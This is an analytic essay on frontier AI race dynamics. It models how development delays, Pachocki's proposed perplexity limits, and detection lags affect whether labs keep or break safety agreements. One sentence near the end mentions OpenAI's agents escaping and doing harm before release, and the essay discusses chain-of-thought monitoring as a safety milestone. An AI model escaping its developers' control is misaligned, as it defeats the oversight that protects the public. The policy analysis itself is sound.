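| How much faster the new model makes research (*s*) | Time lost in a 2-month wait | Generations a year on a 4-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.4 months | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 1 month | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 months | 2.1 |

The wait therefore slows research only a little when each model is slightly more useful to researchers than the one before, but would nearly halt it if new models ever do most of the research. That fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which matters most when the reaction is about to run away. For the same reason, the same 60-day wait may delay the leader more than its rivals. If A's new model doubles the pace of its research and B's raises it by a quarter, A loses 1 month per generation and B loses less than half a month.

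Nobody outside the labs knows *s*. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. But METR compared one period with an earlier one, and the difference between one model and the next, which *s* measures, is likely to be smaller. METR also said the evidence it gathered from Anthropic's staff was very hard to interpret.

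If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, a lab that is catching up might never have to wait, because its new models would only match what the leader had already built. Anthropic has begun to apply a shorter version of the rule to itself, with this trigger. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though the model may still work on safety and security. If Congress adopted the same trigger and B never had to wait, A would still face two 2-month waits before reaching its target. If A's work stopped during the waits, A would finish in month 16, a month after B. If A kept working with its previous model, and each new model made research a quarter faster than the one before, A would lose 0.8 months and keep a lead of 2.2 months.

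Willison (2026) reproduces a proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for an extreme version of this asymmetry. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Leads would shrink, but the frontier could still advance. The leader could make progress with its older models, and a rival could use the best model to overtake it and then come under the restriction itself. Howard's claim that the frontier would, by definition, not advance therefore doesn't follow. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement. His complaint was that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier research and kept others from doing the same.

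### Anthropic's own delays

Parekh notes that Amodei calls the 14-day wait and Anthropic's other steps experiments, and Amodei has said that the company may lengthen the wait. The shortest period he wants in law is 60 days, more than four times as long. By the formula above, a 14-day wait sets Anthropic back about 3 days per generation if a new model makes research a quarter faster, and a week if it doubles the pace. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals, so it could reasonably ask everyone to wait 60 days but accept only 14 when acting by itself.

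Anthropic's other delay is longer, at least six weeks. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, with over 100 more to follow. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

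If lab A did the same and lost the full six weeks, its lead over B would fall from 3 months to about 1.6. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The real loss could be smaller, because researchers can still test ideas on smaller models while a large training run is delayed, and what they learn may make that run better or shorter. But moving 100 people away from capabilities work slows it for as long as they stay away, so the delay could last longer than six weeks.

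Tech Trenches is skeptical of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it alone decides when its precautions are good enough. The company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October 26 share-sale prospectus, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company's rivals did not wait with it. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18.

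### A shared limit on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants all frontier developers to stop at the same level of capability. In a September post, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped labs would slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety standards. On November 22, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way for developers to define a common limit.

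*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next. Its log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its log-perplexity would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4, the same as if it had been choosing blindly among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower scores are better.

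Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI calculates the score on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. On this sample, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models became far more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He uses a general score because developers can't set a limit on a specific ability they don't know is coming.

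Pachocki proposes that developers agree on successive limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and don't cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that he didn't specify the milestone or say who would verify it.

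The effect on A's lead depends on whose safety work counts. Suppose that A would reach the limit in month 12 and B in month 15. Suppose also that A will have adequate monitoring in month 14 and that B, working alone, will have it in month 20.

| When a lab may cross the limit | A crosses | B crosses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its own monitoring is ready | month 14 | month 20 | 6 months |
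| When one lab's monitoring is ready and it shares the method | month 14 | month 15 | 1 month |
| When every lab's monitoring is ready | month 20 | month 20 | none |

Pachocki wrote of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which could mean any of these. Amodei's fifth principle seems closer to the first row, since it would block the training or deployment of models that passed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Under that version, the lead depends on which lab is better at safety, so each lab has a reason to invest in safety but also to keep its methods to itself. In the second row, B benefits from A's work and A loses most of its lead.

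The labs' scores aren't comparable at present, though all of this assumes they are. PYMNTS reports that the head of Microsoft's AI division has made this objection, and Pachocki concedes that developers use different test sets and train on different data. Part of the difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose A and B have equally good models that assign the same overall probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200. If A's model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If B's divides it into 300, its log-perplexity is 0.67. With a limit of 0.70, B would have to stop while A carried on. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this discrepancy, but a lab whose training data resembled the test passages would still score better than its general ability warranted and reach the limit too soon.

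A larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers also improve models afterwards, above all by training them to reason at length before they answer. Pachocki, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, admits that such reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI relied too heavily on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's figures support his warning, since they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have let OpenAI make most of the progress of those years, while a rival that relied on larger pretraining runs would have had to stop.

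## Why would a rival break a delay that all of them prefer?

If labs A and B agree to wait 4 months for safety work but B secretly carries on, A finishes in month 16 and B in month 15, so B wins a race it would otherwise have lost. In the prize example, where the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, breaking the agreement raises B's expected payoff from 0 to 87.8. A has no reason to break it, because if A raced while B waited, it would still win but with a more dangerous system, and its payoff would fall from 91.9 to 90.

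A may still refuse to wait, because it knows what B could gain. Racing is worth 90 to A whatever B does, while waiting is worth 91.9 if B waits too and nothing if B races. A therefore does better to wait only if it is at least 98 percent sure that B will wait.

B is tempted to race only because the 4-month delay is longer than A's 3-month lead. If A were 5 months ahead, it could wait 4 months and still finish first, so B would gain nothing by racing. A longer delay therefore also tempts rivals that are further behind.

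In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar asymmetry between countries. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe in the model. In one of the four situations they identify, called Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races.

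For example, suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, but only 60 percent if it pauses and the laggard races. The winner gets 1, the loser gets nothing, and each loses 3 in a catastrophe. If the leader pauses, the laggard expects 0.10 from pausing too and 0.16 from racing, so it races. With the laggard racing, the leader expects 0.42 from pausing and about 0.32 from racing, so it pauses even knowing that the laggard will race. The laggard would pause too only if the loss from a catastrophe were greater than 4.

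Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two states are almost level, and that both then usually race. So firms can have a reason to defect when they start level as well as when they are behind.

### Two firms that start level

The pacing model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* separates this second reason from the first. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The threshold, which is the level safety has reached, rises at speed *g*. With *α* and *β* as before, a firm with capability *x* whose rival has capability *y* earns profit at rate *e*^(*αx* − *βy*). Once either firm passes the threshold, both face a disaster at hazard rate *λ*.

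Let both firms start exactly on the threshold, with a profit rate of 1, and discount the future at rate *r*. If both pace, moving at the speed of safety, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) with no risk, and each firm is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. Each firm is then worth

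1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

We keep the earlier values of *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, set the discount rate *r* to 3, and assume the hazard *λ* is the same everywhere above the threshold. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing is worth 1/(2 + *λ*). The unit of time is arbitrary, but if the firms discount at 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years, and hazards of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 are 1, 2.3 and 4 percent a year.

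The same profit formula gives the payoffs when one firm races and the other paces forever without responding. The table includes these payoffs for comparison, although the firms can respond in Fudenberg and Koh's game.

| What a firm gets | Profit growth minus hazard | *λ* = 0.3 | *λ* = 0.7 | *λ* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races, its rival paces | 1.5 − *λ* | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
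| Both race | 1 − *λ* | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| It paces, its rival races | −*λ* | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

As before, joint racing beats joint pacing when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5. Racing alone beats joint pacing when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1. These two cutoffs also divide the possible hazards into three regions in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which covers equilibria where each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the level of safety.

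When the hazard is low, at 0.3, racing at all times is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Either firm can guarantee itself 0.43 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it won't accept the 0.40 from permanent joint pacing. Both firms are better off racing together, so the game between them is what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which accumulating risk can turn a Deadlock into a dilemma. In each round, two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over an average race of nine rounds, with a prize of 100 to share, two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, before accounting for the chance that the accumulated risk wipes out their gains. Both would do better by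 being safe only if that chance exceeded about 13 percent.

The public may still lose from a race that suits both firms. At a hazard of 0.3, racing makes the two firms together worth about 0.07 more than pacing does. But a disaster would also harm other people, and after discounting, each unit of that harm adds 0.3/3.3, or about 0.09, to the expected loss. If one unit of time is 30 years, the harm outweighs the firms' gain once it exceeds about 23 years of one firm's starting profits, leaving aside what customers gain from faster progress. Neither firm wants an agreement to delay, so only someone who counts the harm to other people has a reason to impose a delay.

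At an intermediate hazard of 0.7, both firms prefer joint pacing (0.40) to joint racing (0.37), but a firm would do even better by racing while its rival paced (0.45). If the firms could choose only once, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race. Because they can respond to each other, pacing and racing are both equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. If safety isn't too far behind, the leader waits for its rival, and the two then pace together.

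A firm benefits from slowing down in this region only if its rival will slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, a firm starts on the threshold with a small lead. If its rival always races, the firm's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it paces until the rival catches up and then races. The pause brings a short period of safety, which doesn't make up for the lost lead. If the rival would pace after catching up, the same pause would lead to permanent safety, and the leader would choose it.

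When the hazard is high (1.2), joint pacing (0.40) is better even than racing against a rival that never responds (0.37), so neither firm is tempted to defect. If the firms chose once and for all, this would be an assurance game, in which both could still race because each expected the other to. Firms that can respond to each other can avoid that outcome.

If a leader is on the threshold and its rival always races, the leader must pace for 2 units of time to end up one unit of capability lower than if it had raced, because pacing is half a unit slower. This lowers the logarithm of its profit by *α*, which is 2, and avoids an accumulated hazard of 2*λ*. Slowing down is worthwhile at a hazard of 1.2, where the leader avoids 2.4, but not at 0.7, where it would avoid only 1.4. In the high region, a leader will therefore slow down for its own safety, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.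 A firm that is level with its rival can use this by dropping slightly behind, since the rival then becomes the leader and has its own reason to slow down.

Axios and a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, both call the race a prisoner's dilemma, while the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the label fits only the middle column, and only if a rival cannot respond. The same firms can be in any of the three games, depending on a hazard that nobody has measured.

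### The threat to race

At the intermediate hazard, a firm gains nothing by breaking the delay if its rival sees the change in speed at once. The rival starts racing immediately, so the defector's value falls from 0.40 to 0.37, the value of joint racing. A firm is tempted to defect only when its rival takes time to respond. During that time, the defector's profit grows at 1.5 instead of 0.5, which more than makes up for the added hazard of 0.7, and it keeps the lead it has built even after the rival starts racing. The agreement therefore fails if a breach can go undetected for too long.

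The simplest way to sustain pacing is a *grim trigger*, in which both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this threat can sustain permanent joint pacing if and only if each firm prefers that pacing to joint racing. The threat is credible because a firm does best to race when its rival is racing. No credible threat could be stronger, because joint racing gives each firm the lowest payoff it can get in any equilibrium.

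The proof also allows the two firms to have different profit functions, but each firm must prefer joint pacing at every level of capability they would reach. An agreement that suits both firms today can therefore fail because one expects racing to become more profitable later. If firm B believes a particular capability would let it capture the whole market, it has a reason to break the agreement when it gets close to that capability. Firm A knows this, so it has less reason to wait now.

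Under a grim trigger, if a firm briefly exceeds the agreed speed, or its rival wrongly believes that it has, both race forever, although both would be better off if they forgave the breach. Under the pacing equilibrium described above, the leader can instead wait for its rival and restore the agreement, but this works only close to the threshold. Capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous even when development stops, so the firms remain at risk until safety catches up.

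At a hazard of 0.7, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two equally capable firms would rather keep racing if they were more than 0.035 units above the threshold. That much capability adds only 3.6 percent to each firm's profit. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.09 units, which adds 10 percent. Two firms that would have kept an early agreement may therefore refuse the same agreement once their systems are well beyond what safety work can handle.

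In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop together without any threat of punishment. The danger comes from developing a technology rather than using it, and a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh show that if two firms can see each other stop, neither will go beyond the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. At that point, each firm knows that its rival will see it stop and want to stop too. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms, because each stop leaves a smaller group facing the same choice, until only one firm remains and it prefers to stop.

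That argument depends on each firm trusting the others to act in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh study two rational firms that would both prefer to stop at once, but stops take time to observe, and each firm suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes, and at high levels they are very unlikely to race for ever. A firm can therefore break an agreement it likes because it suspects its rival is reckless, even when the rival suspects the same of it.

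### More rivals, faster growth and slower safety

With more than two firms, pacing is harder to sustain if nobody can respond to a breach. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Their race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once how much of its computing power to spend making its models more capable, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up.

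Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that moves every lab together, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for the later payoff. If three labs choose separately, each requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, 0.25 points make up for the later payoff, 0.5 are needed because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from the chance of taking the prize from the others. The total is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four.

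| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs choose separately | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs choose separately | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs choose separately | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan takes the row for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project as an assumption and calculates the other rows to match it, so the direction is more informative than the percentages. In this model, a voluntary pledge to move at the common pace would fail because any single lab would gain by speeding up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose by achieving it.

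The two-firm model also assumes that profits grow for ever, so its formula implies that fast-growing firms would accept large risks. If joint racing doubled profits every year and safety moved at half the racing speed, two level firms would prefer to race at any hazard below 0.35 a year, which corresponds to a 29 percent chance of disaster within a year. But no company's profits can double every year for ever. If profits eventually level off, racing only brings forward gains the firms would have made anyway, while a disaster still destroys all later profits. A smaller hazard is then enough to make both firms prefer pacing.

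A known end date causes a different problem. Suppose the firms' profits will stop on a fixed day and each firm takes a month to respond to a breach. A breach in the last month goes unpunished, so at the intermediate hazard both firms race then. Since they will race in the last month anyway, a breach in the month before has no further consequences either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the agreement fails from the start. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental race designed to avoid this. It lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so players never know that a round is the last. AI companies don't know when their race will end either, but a lab that believed it was a few months from the finish would be in a similar position to a firm nearing a known end date.

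Pacing may also be harder than the example suggests, because the example assumes that safety progress raises the threshold at half the racing speed whatever the firms do. If safety made no progress, keeping to the threshold would mean a permanent pause, worth only 1/3 to each firm. The lower cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the upper from 1 to 2, so at a hazard of 0.7 both firms would prefer to race. In Gan's model, too, neither labs acting separately nor a common rule would slow development if no safety knowledge accumulated during the delay, because waiting would only prolong exposure to the same danger.

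If the firms have to do the safety work themselves, they can defect without going any faster. If the results protect both firms, each would prefer that the other do the research, and both could keep to the agreed speed while the threshold hardly moved. Requiring labs to do more safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race either. In Gan's model, when every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, three competing labs raise the share they devote to capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up.

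### A race with a decisive finish

Firms that earn profits indefinitely always have future profits to lose, but in a race for a single prize, nobody can retaliate after someone wins. If B wins in month 15, A can no longer punish it by racing. A's threat to resume work deters B only if A would resume early enough to finish first.

Even then, the threat may not deter B. In the prize example, B gets nothing if it keeps to the delay and nothing if A catches it in time, so it will defect for any chance of success. The grim trigger works in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a defector loses income it would otherwise have had. Suppose A gave B something to lose in the prize example by promising it 10 for keeping to the delay, perhaps as a share of A's prize, which B would forfeit if A caught it in time. B would then keep to the delay as long as its chance of winning by defecting was below about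 11 percent. But the delay improves A's payoff by only 1.9, so A would not make this promise unless it had other reasons to want the delay.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines the decisive finish in an agreement between two countries. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't find out in time, nobody can stop or punish the defector afterwards. Gan gives these illustrative payoffs, with country A's first:

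| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology, and the cost of development. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A successful breach is worth 0.7 more than cooperation, but a breach caught in time leads to a joint race, which is worth 1.5 less than cooperation. A country therefore does better to comply if its rival has at least a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time, so the threat of a response can deter a breach that would still succeed about two times out of three.

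The other country must also want to carry out the response. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, so it restarts. If a joint race carried a 60 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40, restarting would be worth only 0.4, and the country would rather let its rival win. The rival could then defect without fear of a response, however quickly the breach was discovered. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high hazard removes the temptation to race alone, but with a decisive prize, that temptation can survive even when a joint race is too dangerous for the threat to restart to be credible.

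This happens in Gan's scenario, where a race started at the beginning of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of joint safety research have made a race less deadly. So an agreement could be weakest in its first months, when the two sides have had the least time to learn how to make their systems safe.

A rival's incentive to break a delay also depends on how decisive finishing first is. In Gan's model of several labs, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against any one rival by about 2.5, so a later arrival still has a chance. If a lead counted for half as much, three labs would take 29.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If the prize were awarded by lottery, they would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would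 be 12 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of a race would itself face substantial risks, which gives countries a reason to cooperate. If so, those risks make breaking a delay less valuable, and a weaker threat can deter it.

Overtaking a rival isn't necessarily decisive either. In Gan's scenario for two countries, the follower starts 6 months behind and depends heavily on copying the leader. If it breaks a 36-month pause at the start while the leader waits, it draws level after 12 months. It then has nothing left to copy, and its own research moves at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. When the leader resumes after 36 months, it passes the follower again and reaches the final capability first, in month 39.6. The breach still gives the follower the most advanced AI for at least two years. Whether that would tempt it depends on what it could do with a temporary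 lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres before the pause ended.

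## How quickly must a breach be detected?

When two labs compete for a single prize, the leader's head start sets the deadline for detecting a breach and restarting work. For example, if lab A is 3 months ahead of lab B, and B secretly breaks their 4-month delay from the start, A has to do both within 3 months to finish first. If restarting takes a month, A has 2 months to detect the breach.

In the earlier example where A promised B 10 for keeping to the delay, A would have to detect a breach in under about six weeks on average, because B complied only if its chance of winning by defecting was below about 11 percent. This assumes A is equally likely to discover the breach in any week, given that it hasn't done so yet. B would then have a 37 percent chance of getting past the deadline unnoticed if detection took 3 months on average, and a 5 percent chance if it took 1 month.

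Firms that keep selling their products have no such deadline, because their race never ends. How quickly they must detect a breach depends on how much a defector gains before its rival responds.

### The lead a defector can build

Fudenberg and Koh add a lag to their pacing model by assuming that a firm's new models become public only after a fixed time *L*. Suppose firms A and B have both been moving at the speed of safety, *g*, and B switches to racing, at speed 1. A keeps pacing for time *L*, until B's first faster model becomes public. B gains 1 − *g* on A in each unit of time, so it is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead when A finds out. A then races too, but neither firm can exceed speed 1, so A never catches up.

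The table shows what happens after a defection if the lag is 4 months and a firm working safely advances at half the speed of one that races. It measures capability in months of full-speed work, starting from the level both firms had reached when B defected.

| Month | B's newest internal model | A's newest internal model | B's public model | A's public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
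| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

For the first 4 months, customers see no difference. In month 4, A notices that B's releases are speeding up and starts to race, but A's releases stay slow until month 8 because they come from work it did while pacing. After that, B stays 2 months ahead. If A also needed 2 months to decide and restart, the effective lag would be 6 months and B's lead would be 3 months.

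### The longest tolerable lag

Whether this lead makes defection worthwhile depends on the hazard. With *α*, *β*, *r* and *λ* as in the pacing model without lags, and a constant hazard, a firm that defects against a rival with lag *L* gets

*B*(*L*) = (1 − *e*^(−*aL*)) / *a* + *e*^(−*aL*) / *b*,

where *a* = *r* − (*α* − *βg*) + *λ* and *b* = *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*. The first term covers the time before the rival's response takes effect and the second the time after it. Each rate is the discount rate minus the growth of the defector's profits, plus the hazard. A firm that keeps pacing gets *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

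*B*(*L*) rises with the lag because a defector always prefers to go unnoticed for longer. The longest tolerable lag, *L*∗, satisfies *B*(*L*∗) = *P*(0). Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4 divides the possible hazards at the same two cutoffs as before. Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), joint pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag. Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, it is an equilibrium if and only if *L* is at most *L*∗. At or above (1 − *g*)*α*, it is an equilibrium at any lag.

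The values used earlier were *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = ½, which make pacing worth 0.4. At a hazard of 0.7, *a* is 2.2 and *b* is 2.7, so

*B*(*L*) = 0.4545 − 0.0842*e*^(−2.2*L*).

This equals 0.4 when *e*^(−2.2*L*) is 0.648, and so when *L* is 0.434/2.2, or about 0.20. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag | Defector's lead after that lag |
|---|---|---|
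| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

These lags are illustrative and are measured in the model's units of time. At the earlier conversion of 30 years to a unit, a lag of 0.20 is almost 6 years, but profits would grow by only about 3 percent a year when both firms race. If racing doubled profits every year, a unit would be about 17 months and the same lag about 3.4 months, but the firms would have to discount at more than 200 percent a year. Neither version describes a real AI company, so an inspector can't use the table to decide how many weeks of lag are acceptable.

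The direction of the effects is more useful than the exact figures. Progress in safety research can partly make up for slow detection. At a hazard of 0.7, the longest tolerable lag is 0.07 if safety moves at 40 percent of racing speed, 0.20 at 50 percent and 0.55 at 60 percent. From 65 percent upwards, any lag is tolerable. Stronger rivalry also lengthens the tolerable lag. If *β* is 1.5 instead of 1, a lead is worth more to the defector, but both firms also gain more from holding back together, and the tolerable lag rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

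Quick detection doesn't guarantee that firms will pace, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard in this version of the model. A firm that starts level with a rival that always races can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's models still determine how far the frontier is beyond safety. This is consistent with the earlier result that a leader will slow down when the hazard is high. That result came from a stricter test, which requires racing to be sensible from every possible starting point, including one where a firm is already ahead.

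Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody until they become public. This leaves out one of the main reasons to build a model in secret, to use it for research. If hidden models made B's research a quarter faster, B would do 5 months of work during the 4-month lag and lead by 3 months instead of 2, so the tolerable lag would be shorter. But an internal model can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, and that risk might deter some defectors.

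The lag is also fixed, whereas a real defector could postpone a release to stay hidden. In the model, postponing would reduce the defector's income. In a race for a decisive prize, the defector would lose almost nothing by postponing and might not release any AI system until it had won.

The proposition implies that a firm can benefit from exposing its own internal progress. If it can't cheat unseen, its rival has less reason to fear waiting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators based inside the companies could shorten the detection lag.

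### When firms stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so its rival has to notice a stop rather than a breach. Slow detection hurts the firm that cooperates by stopping, because its rival carries on unaware.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier has a ceiling, the point already described where a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh also find a floor, the point where a firm would stop if it were a monopolist, with a rival that never advanced from its starting point. In every equilibrium, either both firms stop at the ceiling or they stop at different times, both before reaching it.

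In the example where a firm that is level with its rival gains 0.8 in profit growth by continuing alone, suppose the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, per unit of time. Fudenberg and Koh use these values in one of their charts, and their formulas give the following stopping points.

| Stopping point | Time | Hazard at that time | Chance that disaster has already happened |
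|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms if they could commit to stop together | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both firms stop at the ceiling. So perfect observation prevents an endless race, but the chance of disaster in this example is still 78 percent. If both planned to stop at 1.01, where the hazard is 0.30, each would do better to continue, because continuing alone still adds 0.8 to its profit growth. A rule that made both stop at 1.01 would reduce the chance of disaster to 22 percent and leave both firms better off.

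The ceiling depends on stops being permanent. If a firm could restart, the threat of restarting might support the earlier stop, much as the threat of racing supports pacing. But it could also sustain a race beyond the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh say they are still working on that case.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If systems already built stayed dangerous, firms would compare the gain from continuing with the ratio of the *increase* in the hazard to the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. With the values above, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, because a firm already facing a severe hazard has little left to lose. The gain of 0.8 is larger, so there would be no ceiling.

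### Stops that take time to notice

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm notices its rival has stopped only after a random delay. As in the example of lab A, a firm that hasn't yet noticed is equally likely to do so at any moment. The news is always correct, but until it arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival has stopped or is still developing.

The numerical example uses a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rate of 1. If one unit of time is a year, that hazard rate implies a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year that development continues. A firm is worth 10 times its current profit if both firms stop now and 1.18 times if both race forever. A firm that stops first is worth 0.74 times its current profit if its rival never notices, and close to 10 times if its rival notices almost at once.

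Stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the average detection lag is below 15 years. This limit is surprisingly long because a safe outcome is worth much more than a race, so stopping is worthwhile even when the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before disaster strikes. In general, the limit is (*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*), with *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25 in the example. As in the pacing model, firms can tolerate longer lags when the technology is more dangerous or the rivalry stronger. Beyond the limit, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium, but equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

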